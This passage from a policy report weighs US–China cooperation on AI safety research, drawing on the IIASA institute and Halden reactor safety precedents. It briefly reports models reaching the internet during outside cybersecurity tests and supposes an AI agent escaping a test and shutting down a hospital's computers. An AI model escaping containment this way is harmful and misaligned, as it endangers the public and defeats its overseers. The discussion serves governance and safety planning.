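| Interface used from the center | Well protected | Exposed unless the developer limits and monitors use | Mostly protected; detailed outputs reveal some design | A ban on foreign users blocks it |
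| Secure environment | Well protected | Protected if reviewers limit the text that leaves | Depends on careful review | May still need approval for foreign researchers |
| Embedded evaluators | Well protected if the weights stay on company systems | Mostly protected | Exposed, because people learn from documents and colleagues | A ban can cover foreign staff on site |
| Copy of the weights at the center | Exposed | Exposed | Partly exposed | Probably needs government permission |

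The fear of theft is reasonable because evaluators are attractive targets. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key to public models, and attackers later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A similar breach at a center that held frontier weights could be far worse, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

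Trade secrets are harder to protect when one organization works with several competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator may unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. A center could assign a separate team to each developer and make researchers wait before switching teams. But it would then lose some of the benefit of having people who can compare different companies' models.

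Outside testing can also cause accidents. OpenAI has reported incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. In one case, UK AISI had enabled internet access to make the test more realistic. A center that wants models without their usual safeguards would have to show that it can contain them at least as well as the developer can.

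A secure environment on the developer's servers, with a few embedded researchers, is probably the best compromise for most studies. It gives a center white-box access without creating another copy of the weights, but the developer would control the servers and could cut off access. Keeping a copy of the weights at the center would prevent this but carries the greatest security risk, so a center might reasonably ask for weights only after a model is no longer near the frontier.

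## Which safety research can rival states share?

A center that included both the United States and China would probably get less access to frontier models than a center for allies. It would have to focus on research that each government is willing to let the other see. That willingness depends on what a rival could learn from the work or do with it.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name four risks:

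- The research could make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could improve the rival's AI systems in particular.
- It could expose sensitive information about other technology. For example, researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a power grid may need to know where the grid is weak.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

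The two risks about capabilities don't always occur together, since research can make both countries' AI more capable without helping the rival catch up. Suppose the leading country's best model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and its rival's best model can complete 8-hour tasks. If the two countries discover a method that increases both task lengths by a quarter, they reach 20 and 10 hours, and the leader's model can still complete tasks twice as long. But if the leader already knew the method and shares it, the rival reaches 10 hours while the leader stays at 16. A government that cares mainly about its lead might accept the joint discovery but would refuse to share the method. A government that fears more capable AI in general would dislike both, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it might decide against some safety research even when working alone.

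### How safety research makes models more useful

Training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the standard example of capability spillover. People see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that about 73% of people will prefer A. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that score higher.

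RLHF helps with alignment because people can often recognize a good answer even if they can't write a rule for it. It also makes a much better product. A model fresh from the first stage of training may respond to "How do I reset my router?" with more questions about routers, because many web pages list such questions. After RLHF, it gives the customer the steps, which it may have already learned in the first stage.

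*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, says that RLHF works for whatever values the raters reward, including Chinese Communist Party ideology. It also describes less direct spillovers. Interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which help developers with few chips, such as Chinese companies under US export controls. Developers can also repurpose evaluations. If a program can automatically detect whether a model has broken into a test computer, a developer can use it to reward a model for breaking in.

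Cooperation causes only part of this spillover. Chinese developers could have read about any method that American researchers would have published anyway, without a joint project. The added risk comes from unpublished knowledge, such as practical tricks that people pick up working side by side.

### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues use their four risks to assess cooperation on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They judge cooperation to be easier on verification and protocols, but they don't advise rivals against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations.

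| Area | Effect on capabilities | Sensitive information | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Usually small | Inspectors may see chips and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very small | Little, unless the protocols are very detailed | A country could push standards that favor its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared tools and chips can also help build stronger models | Possible details of existing national systems | Backdoors and misuse of shared chips |
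| Evaluations | Small, except for methods that bring out a model's full abilities | A serious problem in tests of cyber and weapons skills | Joint tests may require privileged access to models |

#### Verification

Verification means checking a claim someone has already made about an AI system or the equipment behind it. An investigator verifying that a developer used a particular dataset needs only a yes or no, while one trying to find out what data the developer used might have to look through everything.

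States can verify compliance with an AI treaty without learning much about one another's models. Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10 million chip-hours, and a developer reports that it used 5,000 chips for 60 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. An inspector has to confirm the total but doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model or what the model can do. The Open Skies Treaty also limited what inspections could reveal. Its members could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

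Working together on verification can still reveal too much to a rival. An inspector who visits a data center to count chips may also notice how its owner protects it, and engineers who design a tamper-proof meter for a chip may need to know how the chip works. Some proposed meters avoid this problem because they don't depend on the chip's design. A rival that helps build these tools could also add a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people who find flaws.

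Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, is a partial exception. It could uncover properties of a model that its developer didn't know about, and some of these might help in building better models. But current methods are far too limited for language models, so this is not yet much of a worry.

Rivals are also more likely to trust tools they develop together, as the scientists who met in Venice recognized. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear verification for a similar reason.

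The framework's 22 authors all list institutions in Europe or North America. Chinese officials might weigh the risks differently. For example, they might be reluctant to let foreign inspectors learn how well China's own AI chips perform.

#### Protocols

Protocols are written procedures for developing and using AI that specify, for example, when to report an accident or what test result should trigger extra safeguards. They mostly record what all parties already know, so sharing them reveals little. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an interim scientific report on AI safety in May 2024. A think tank under a Chinese ministry has published safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed.

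Rivals could agree on standards for protecting model weights without showing each other their security systems. The standards might specify how an outside inspector should test the protection, while each developer kept its design secret. But standards that were too detailed could reveal weaknesses.

The main danger is political, since a member could turn a safety standard into a trade barrier. World Trade Organization rules favor international standards over national ones, and Bucknall and colleagues say China has used this to make foreign companies follow standards that Chinese firms had promoted. They consider such misuse exceptional, but a center would still need rules to prevent it.

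Governments can also write protocols without a center, as the network of national institutes has done for evaluation, though without China.

#### Infrastructure

Infrastructure for safety research includes software and computing clusters. Sharing evaluation software such as UK AISI's Inspect poses little risk because it reveals nothing sensitive about national systems. Bucknall and colleagues also see little risk in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor AI agents, compared with evaluating the agents' underlying models.

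A shared computing cluster is much harder to arrange, because the chips that run a safety experiment one day can train a model for cyberattacks the next. Members could watch how everyone used the cluster, so a rival would struggle to gain a large advantage in secret. But members would have to agree on what each of them may run.

US policy is moving away from this kind of sharing. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities can rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A center that gave Chinese researchers time on advanced American chips would probably need an exemption, even if the chips were in a third country.

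#### Evaluations

Research on how to evaluate a model well can make the model more capable, even though running the evaluation does not. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators look for ways to get better answers from it. Asking models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Developers of dangerous systems can also use a difficult test to check whether they are making progress.

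Whether rival states can share a safety test depends partly on its subject. Rivals can compare how often models make false or biased statements without discussing military secrets. They can also help each other test models in several languages. Tests of whether a model can attack computer networks or help build a biological weapon are much more sensitive, because a realistic test may contain knowledge that governments want to protect. Secure computing environments can keep some test questions secret, but the partners would still have to trust the people who run those environments.

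### What the framework leaves out

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation but leave the benefits for later work, which limits what a center can conclude from their ranking. Suppose a joint study of biased answers has a benefit of 2 and a risk of 1, while one of AI cyberattacks has a benefit of 20 and a risk of 8. The bias study is safer, but its net benefit is only 1, compared with 12 for the cyberattack study. Of the two low-risk areas, verification probably has more to gain from a joint center than protocols do, because protocols need less original research.

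The four areas also leave out most research on changing models to make them safer, which is the main thing a center could add to existing cooperation. The same risks apply to this research, but to varying degrees. A general training method such as RLHF has a large spillover, while a fix for one known fault, such as a tendency to give in to a user's mistaken opinion, should have a smaller one. If researchers develop the fix on a small open-weight model, they also need no secret data and very few chips. Rivals could therefore share some alignment research if they chose narrow problems and published the results.

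### The argument for avoiding technical work

RAND's commentary, published three months before the framework, recommends more caution. It favors US talks with China about risk management, accident reporting, thresholds for dangerous behavior, and how to run a safety institute. Discussing these subjects would reveal few technical secrets. The United States might also learn about incident reporting from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of it.

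RAND draws on the history of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and experts from the two countries had already been in contact. Without such contact, the United States later found it harder to cooperate with China and Pakistan. RAND therefore wants American and Chinese AI experts to get to know each other now, even if they share little technology.

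The same history provides an argument against sharing. American officials feared that better controls would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. RAND worries that safer AI could similarly encourage China to use AI in more military systems, where even an improved model might fail and start a crisis.

Whether this is a good reason to withhold a safety method depends on what China would do without it. If its armed forces would wait for a more reliable system, the method might bring forward a dangerous use. If they would use the unreliable system anyway, withholding the method would make an accident more likely. RAND doesn't show which is more likely. It also accepts that nontechnical cooperation could have the same effect.

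RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This is a good reason to be careful about sharing general training methods, but a weaker reason to avoid sharing verification research, which usually doesn't improve either country's models.

The United States would also benefit directly if some Chinese models were safer. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove most of today's safeguards, so a method that made safeguards harder to remove would help protect both American and Chinese networks.

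Even nontechnical agreements may need technical work, because two rival governments can't apply a limit on dangerous AI abilities without a test they both trust.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from both countries have been willing to discuss technical questions. On April 26, 2025, more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore and agreed on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark among its authors, along with Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a commentary on the OECD's website, reports that participants came from 11 countries.

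Their list covers building trustworthy systems as well as testing and monitoring them, so it includes the model-training work that RAND sees as carrying a high risk of spillover. The list is some evidence that Chinese and Western scientists see similar technical problems, though an agreement to share the results would be much harder to reach.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge common views or pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they pursue those goals together. The Singapore document is an example of coordination. The *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, published by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), reports that participants in that later meeting called the document important for future discussions. The organizers kept it open to comments, and scientists produced a new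 edition in 2026. These steps continued the discussion, but a joint laboratory or fund would require governments to commit money and decide what their researchers may share.

### Research ties between the United States and China

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. On AI safety papers, China overtook the UK in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and has stayed ahead since, but most American safety papers have no foreign coauthor. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they can't show how well these ties have survived recent tensions.

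Past cooperation on general AI research shows why governments worry about spillover. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. In 2015, a team there introduced residual networks, which add shortcuts between a network's layers and make very deep networks much easier to train. The method spread beyond Microsoft and advanced AI around the world.

An American institute had a harder time finding an official partner in China. In January 2025, RAND found no national Chinese body like the US AI Safety Institute, though several Chinese organizations did similar work and some of their senior staff supported international cooperation. The next month, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. Because the association brings together existing organizations, a foreign partner would probably still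 have to negotiate with several of them, and with the government, before starting a large project.

### The dialogue of autumn 2026

Official talks have developed more slowly than research ties. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

China and the United States discussed AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, in talks led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the US government named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." Yeni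 Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the talks planned for November as the inaugural ones.

The White House did not give a starting date for the channel. It also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). China welcomed the dialogue but still wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

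The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Of the announced plans, this exchange comes closest to safety research. It should be fairly easy if officials only compare procedures, but comparing ways to elicit a model's cyberattack abilities will raise the risks that make evaluations hard to share.

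Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the countries to work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Trump then announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails," but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about their content or timing. The next round of the China-US AI dialogue was set for November 27, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

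None of these announcements commits the countries to joint research. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship would allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The dialogue is also tied to trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt it.

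The incident channel could still require joint technical work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify the other country. He suggested that technical staff at existing safety institutions could run the channel.

Suppose an AI agent from one rival state shuts down a hospital's computers in another. The first government says the agent escaped during a test, but the second suspects a deliberate attack. To judge the claim, the second government would need records of what the agent did and a way to check that nobody had altered them. American and Chinese researchers could develop such a method with simulated incidents and open-weight models, without giving each other access to a frontier model.

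## What did the East–West institute IIASA achieve, and what were its limits?

American and Soviet scientists worked together at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, from the early 1970s until the end of the Cold War. The institute is the closest precedent for an AI safety center that includes both the United States and China. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study how the parts of a large problem affect one another. A study of a river, for example, might cover the farms and factories that pollute it, the cities that drink from it, and the cost of cleaning it.

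### Six years of talks

In 1966, advisers to President Lyndon Johnson suggested an East–West institute as one of several ways to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) describes in detail what followed, though McDonald worked at IIASA and relied mainly on American documents. Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, who by then ran the Ford Foundation, to pursue the idea. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of Premier Aleksei Kosygin.

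The two sides wanted different things from the institute. The White House hoped that contact would gradually soften the Soviet system. The Soviets wanted to learn American methods of managing large organizations and hoped to get Western computers. In May 1970, they gave the American negotiator a confidential paper hinting that they might not join unless the United States exempted the institute from its embargo on computer exports. The Americans ignored the hint, and the Soviets dropped the matter. McDonald thinks such differences made agreement easier, because each side could often get what it cared about most.

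Political crises slowed the talks but did not end them. In June 1968, the Soviets, Poles and East Germans stayed away from a planning meeting in England because of tensions over Berlin. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, yet by October Gvishiani was again discussing the institute with the British and Italian negotiators. Organizations from 12 countries signed the charter in London on October 4, 1972.

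### How the founders divided control

One of the hardest problems in founding IIASA was how to include East Germany, which the United States and West Germany did not recognize. Howard Raiffa, the first director, recalls in IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years* that the founders solved it by making the institute nongovernmental. Scientific academies and similar organizations became the members, although governments still supplied the money. In the United States, the National Science Foundation paid the National Academy of Sciences, which paid IIASA. An AI center might need a similar arrangement to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but which China claims as its own territory.

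The German problem also helped settle the location. The Americans preferred London or Paris, where they expected to find more good researchers. The Soviets preferred Vienna because it was neutral and cheap. Austria offered a former Habsburg palace at Laxenburg, about 15 kilometers from the city, along with tax privileges. France could have matched the privileges only through a formal agreement between governments, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one that included East Germany.

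The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of a $3 million budget. The other ten members split the rest, so each owed about $100,000. An American would direct the institute and a Soviet would chair its council. The draft charter required three-quarters of the founding members for council decisions. Five members came from the East and seven from the West, so either bloc could stop a decision, but the council almost always worked by consensus.

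The director chose the researchers, though in the early years Raiffa had to pick Soviet staff from lists that Moscow gave him. He hired everyone on fixed-term contracts, partly because he could not predict which Eastern candidates would do well. The Eastern members and Japan also wanted to approve publications before they appeared, but they settled for a disclaimer that each publication gave only its authors' views. An AI center would need a similar rule to stop members from suppressing findings about their own companies' models.

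The founders agreed early to exclude military and strategic subjects. Raiffa also favored long-range problems because he expected governments to interfere less with them. The council was even more cautious, and in 1974 it rejected an informal summer exercise on the economics of seabed mining because governments were then negotiating the law of the sea.

### The acid rain model

IIASA's most useful product for governments was probably RAINS, a computer model of acid rain. Sulfur from power stations drifts across borders and falls on other countries' lakes and forests, so a country that cleans up its own power stations may mainly be helping its neighbors. RAINS linked four calculations:

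1. It estimated each country's sulfur emissions from the fuels it burned.
2. It estimated the cost of different ways to cut them, such as switching to cleaner fuel or removing sulfur from smoke.
3. It used a model of winds and rainfall to estimate how much of each country's sulfur landed on each part of a map of Europe.
4. It compared that amount with the critical load, which is roughly the most that the local soil and water can take without lasting damage.

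The model could then search for the cheapest cuts that met a target. Suppose countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulfur a year. A forest receives 10% of A's emissions and 2% of B's, or 12,000 tonnes in total, but can tolerate only 8,000. If both countries cut by the same percentage, each must cut a third of its emissions, or about 67,000 tonnes in total. If only A cuts, 40,000 tonnes is enough. At €500 a tonne, the equal cuts cost about €33 million and the targeted ones €20 million. Cuts in B would be the better choice only if they cost less than a fifth as much per tonne as cuts in A.

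RAINS couldn't determine who should pay. In the example, A bears the whole cost of the cheaper plan, so it might still prefer equal cuts. But the negotiators could argue about this using the same figures.

McDonald reports that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe had used the RAINS model since 1986 as the main scientific support for its negotiations on air pollution. A 1985 protocol had set the same target for every country, a cut in sulfur emissions of at least 30%. For the next protocol, in 1994, negotiators started from RAINS calculations and gave countries different limits. Europe's sulfur emissions fell a great deal, but the collapse of heavy industry in the East and the move from coal to gas would have reduced them anyway, so it is hard to say how much the model contributed.

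RAINS was useful partly because governments were already negotiating and needed a shared calculation. An AI center could look for a similar opening, such as the planned US–China channel for reporting AI incidents. Without one, a good technical result might have no obvious user. RAINS also relied on information that governments were willing to share, such as how much coal they burned. Comparable information about AI, such as how a developer trained its latest model, is often a trade secret.

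### The energy study and its critics

IIASA's largest project of the 1970s, a study of how the world could meet its energy needs until 2030, was less well received. Its director, Wolf Häfele, was a German physicist who had led West Germany's work on fast breeder reactors. The results were published in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*. In the highest scenario, energy demand grew several times over, with large increases in nuclear power and coal.

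In 1984, Bill Keepin and Brian Wynne, who had both worked at IIASA, severely criticized its energy study. The study presented its scenarios as the product of a set of linked computer models. Keepin found that the energy supply results were almost the same as the researchers' input assumptions, so the models had added very little. He also found that small changes in assumed costs could produce a very different mix of fuels.

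For example, suppose a model always picks the cheapest source of electricity. If nuclear power costs 50 and coal costs 52, the model builds only nuclear plants. If nuclear power costs 5% more, at 52.5, the model builds only coal plants. Nobody could predict costs 50 years ahead to within 5%, so the choice of nuclear power would depend on a guess. Modelers usually prevent these sudden switches by limiting how fast each source can grow, but then the limits largely determine the answer.

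Häfele and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied that the scenarios were not predictions. They said the models were mainly for checking that assumptions about different fuels and regions were consistent, and that expert judgment was a proper part of the work. This is a fair defense of using scenarios, but a weaker answer to the complaint that the study made judgment look like calculation, because many readers would have trusted the numbers more than they deserved.

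McDonald, who helped write one of the study's two volumes, mentions "controversial successes" in IIASA's record but does not discuss this dispute. He reports that outside reviewers, including several hired by the National Science Foundation, found both good and weak projects and always recommended further support. In 1993, IIASA's council set up three committees of outside experts to review all its research in turn.

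Having researchers from many countries did not protect the energy study from this problem, and it would not protect an AI center. Suppose a center reported that a new safeguard would prevent 90% of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks. If that figure depended mostly on a guess about how hard attackers would try, governments would need to know that before relying on it. The center should publish its code and assumptions so that critics can change them and see how the results change.

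### Did contact change anyone's mind?

Many individual partnerships worked well. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Soviet mathematician, met at IIASA in 1981 and wrote at least 13 papers together there. IIASA says their work made population forecasts more reliable.

IIASA's effect on governments is harder to find. McDonald considers the bridge-building a success because people from both blocs worked together for 17 years of the Cold War, largely without interference. But he found little evidence that their better mutual understanding systematically reached policymakers in any member country. Solly Zuckerman, the British scientist who helped negotiate the charter, wrote in 1988 that there was so far "little to boast about" in East–West understanding. Supporters of an AI center should therefore be careful about promising that friendships between researchers will calm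 relations between their governments.

### Spying allegations and the loss of American money

IIASA did no confidential research, and Raiffa never locked his office. Colleagues suspected several staff members from both blocs of working for intelligence agencies. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and Eastern European agents were mostly there to watch their own countries' citizens.

In 1981, the British magazine *Now!* alleged that Arkady Belozerov, a Soviet official who managed IIASA's external relations, was involved in spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned immediately and went home. The allegation did more damage because Ronald Reagan had just become president and wanted to isolate the Soviet Union.

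The Reagan administration's first budget proposal led the National Science Foundation to drop IIASA on the grounds that other programs mattered more, the Soviets gave too little in return, and the research was poor. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration removed it again for 1983 and added national security as a fourth reason. Congress rejected the first three reasons and doubted the evidence for the fourth, but left the security question to the president. In March 1982, the president's science adviser confirmed the withdrawal and also cited the repression in Poland.

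People still disagree about whether the Soviets seriously misused IIASA. According to McDonald, some say the classified record fully justifies the American decision, while others call that record an embarrassment to US intelligence.

IIASA's nongovernmental design allowed the United States to remain a member without its government. The National Academy of Sciences left, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences replaced it on January 1, 1983. It raised $1.15 million for that year, or 57% of its dues, and the other members accepted the shortfall. The Soviet Union nearly left too, but Gvishiani organized support in Moscow, and the Soviet member kept paying $1.92 million a year. Britain's Royal Society withdrew, and its intended successor could not find the money to join.

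IIASA's small budget helped it survive, because foundations and companies could cover more than half of a $2 million bill. They would struggle to replace a government's share of a laboratory as large as the proposed Sentinel.

U.S. government funding returned slowly. From 1984, the United States would consider funding individual projects after a security review. The American Academy submitted its first large proposal in October 1985, and the National Security Council rejected it in March 1987. Later proposals did better, but each review took 14 to 15 months. This delay would be far worse for AI research. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 13-fold in 15 months. By the time a center got permission to study a model, people might have stopped using it.

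Computers remained a concern throughout. IIASA lists the first permanent computer network links for East–West research among its achievements. Some American officials saw such links as a possible way for the Soviets to reach Western computers. IIASA rearranged its international connections during the 1980s, and in 1989 two security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspected the site. The US government also clarified its export rules for the institute's equipment.

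In December 1989, as the Cold War was ending, the White House decided to support IIASA again. President George H. W. Bush wanted more international research on climate change. IIASA's members considered closing the institute because it had done its job, but instead gave it a new program on global environmental, economic and technological change.

### IIASA today

IIASA still brings the United States and China together, and listed both as members in early 2025. The United States was once again represented by its National Academy of Sciences, and China by its National Natural Science Foundation, which joined in 2002. The Chinese work covers subjects such as air pollution, population and rural energy. Ties with Chinese universities have continued, and in November 2026 Tsinghua University gave IIASA's director general an honorary doctorate.

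The institute has also kept its old diplomatic purpose. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, IIASA published a statement urging countries to strengthen scientific cooperation during armed conflicts and other crises. According to FWF, Austria's science fund, the institute has more than 400 researchers from 53 countries.

American and Chinese researchers writing in *Nature* cite IIASA as an example of a "safe zone," a field where cooperation is valuable and politics interferes relatively little. They want scientists in both countries to identify more such fields. Fixing known faults in open-weight models might qualify, but testing models' cyberattack skills almost certainly would not.

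### Copying IIASA for AI

In *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, published in The National Interest, Anthony De Luca-Baratta proposes an International AI Safety Institute modeled on IIASA. The United States and China would jointly fund the institute, which would hire leading researchers from around the world. If that proved too ambitious, each country could promise grants for safety research at home, with a yearly conference and informal contact between researchers and officials.

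De Luca-Baratta argues that such an institute would need little trust because it would do only technical alignment research, most of which scientists publish anyway. The two countries could go on competing to build AI. He also notes that Washington and Moscow founded IIASA while the United States was at war with Soviet-backed North Vietnam, so rivals don't need good relations to cooperate on a narrow subject. The history of the negotiations supports him on this.

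It supports him less on espionage. He writes that spying and theft never became major problems at IIASA because it did no secret research. That may be true of theft, since there was little to steal. But the institute lost a senior official over a single spying allegation, and security fears were part of why it went years without American government funding. A US–China institute could suffer the same damage even if nobody stole anything.

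His funding plan also omits the additional member countries that helped IIASA survive. Bundy decided early to include them, partly to make the institute more stable, and McDonald thinks it would have been much less likely to last through the 1980s with only two members. If two governments split the cost of an AI institute evenly and one leaves, the institute loses half its budget. Under IIASA's original formula, it would lose a third, and the remaining members would have a reason to keep it open until the missing country returned.

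The comparison between IIASA and an AI safety institute is weakest on access to sensitive technology. Researchers at IIASA could study forests, rivers and energy use without asking any member for secret or commercially valuable technology. An AI institute could work the same way, and leave its offices unlocked as Raiffa did, if it used only published methods and open-weight models. But it couldn't then examine the newest closed models. If it brought those models in, they would be worth stealing, and American developers and officials would have good reason to object to Chinese staff.

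IIASA's founders also avoided strategic subjects, but both governments now treat AI itself as strategic. A strict version of the founders' rule would exclude research on cyberattacks and biological weapons, including some of the most urgent safety questions. A mutual veto would probably have the same effect, because each country could block any study that might embarrass its companies or reveal something about its defenses.

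Setting up a new institute could also take too long. IIASA's founders needed six years to agree on a charter, which is longer than ChatGPT had existed by the autumn of 2026. The two governments could save some of that time by starting an AI safety program at IIASA, where both countries already have members. This has a partial precedent from 1989, when American officials considered turning IIASA into a regional climate research center instead of building one from scratch. The program would still need AI researchers, computing power and the approval of IIASA's other members, and the US government might worry about it as much as it once worried about the institute's computers.

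## What does international reactor safety research show?

Cooperation on reactor safety is a harder test than IIASA's work on rivers and energy use, because many of the countries involved also compete to sell reactors.

### How competitors came to share experiments

A typical power reactor holds its uranium fuel in thousands of thin metal tubes, called cladding. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Unless emergency systems replace the water quickly, the cladding can burst and the fuel can melt.

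Companies won't deliberately break a pipe in a working power plant to study the effects, so engineers simulate accidents with computer programs, called codes, and check the codes against experiments in smaller facilities. The experiments are expensive, but the physics is the same whoever built the reactor. Fell and Modro (1990), in *An Account of the OECD LOFT Project*, add that an accident anywhere hurts the nuclear industry worldwide, and that each country needs its own experts to judge whether a reactor is safe.

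Competition held cooperation back for a time. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, began by setting up joint projects in reactor research and development. After companies started selling light-water reactors, now the most common type, interest in alternatives fell and the NEA started no new joint projects for years. By 1982, research budgets were shrinking and governments wanted to show that they had used all the available evidence on safety. This allowed joint safety research to grow while companies continued to develop reactors separately.

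### The Halden Reactor Project

The oldest NEA joint project is in Halden, Norway, where the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) ran a research reactor. Seven countries signed the founding agreement in 1958 and members have renewed it every three years since, according to NEA (2008). The reactor started up in 1959 and had a maximum power of 25 megawatts, less than 1% of the heat output of a large commercial reactor.

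By 1999, the Halden Reactor Project had 14 full and 11 associate members from 21 countries. Norway paid about 35% of the joint program's cost, according to IFE's *The Halden Reactor Project*, or about 30%, according to World Nuclear News' *Opportunities from Halden closure discussed*, and the other members paid the rest. NEA's *Halden Reactor Project* now lists both the United States and China as participants, so the two rivals already take part in the same safety project in another sensitive technology.

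Researchers at Halden studied how fuel and reactor steel age, and how operators make mistakes in control rooms. In one series of tests, they studied what happens when heavily used fuel loses its cooling. They put a short fuel rod in the reactor, removed the water around it and let it heat up until the cladding swelled and burst. In some tests, the fuel broke into fragments, which could collect in the swollen part of the cladding or escape through the opening. These results matter to power companies because they save money by keeping fuel in a reactor longer.

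Specialists in many countries checked their codes against the measurements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, also used Halden's results as a technical basis for its guidance to the industry, according to NRC (1999).

Halden's members shared the results of the joint program with one another, but companies could also pay for private tests under separate contracts with their own rules for who could see the results. At the end of 2023, five years after the reactor closed, IFE gave the members and the NEA a database of the project's past fuel and materials research. Other NEA countries can now request the data, but they could not get the full collection before then.

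#### Why the reactor closed

IFE decided in June 2018 to close the Halden reactor permanently. The institute had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear operations in seven years and needed emergency money from the Norwegian government, according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*. Many countries considered the reactor a strategic asset, but IFE, an independent foundation, carried the financial risk of running it.

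An AI center could repeat this mistake if its members paid for individual studies but left the host to pay for the computing cluster. The founding agreement should specify who pays when equipment breaks, electricity prices rise, or a member leaves.

#### The altered test data

In 2019, while IFE was interviewing employees about the closure and planning a new database of old results, it learned that earlier staff might have altered test data. An investigation found misconduct in five private projects for four customers between 1995 and 2003.

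The Norwegian nuclear regulator's audit, DSA's *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024), explains how the staff altered test data. Instruments in the reactor produced electrical signals, which a program converted into temperatures and pressures. In some projects, staff added a hidden step that adjusted the signals before the conversion. If a customer had ordered a test at 300 °C and the water reached only 290 °C, the hidden step could make the customer's record show 300 °C.

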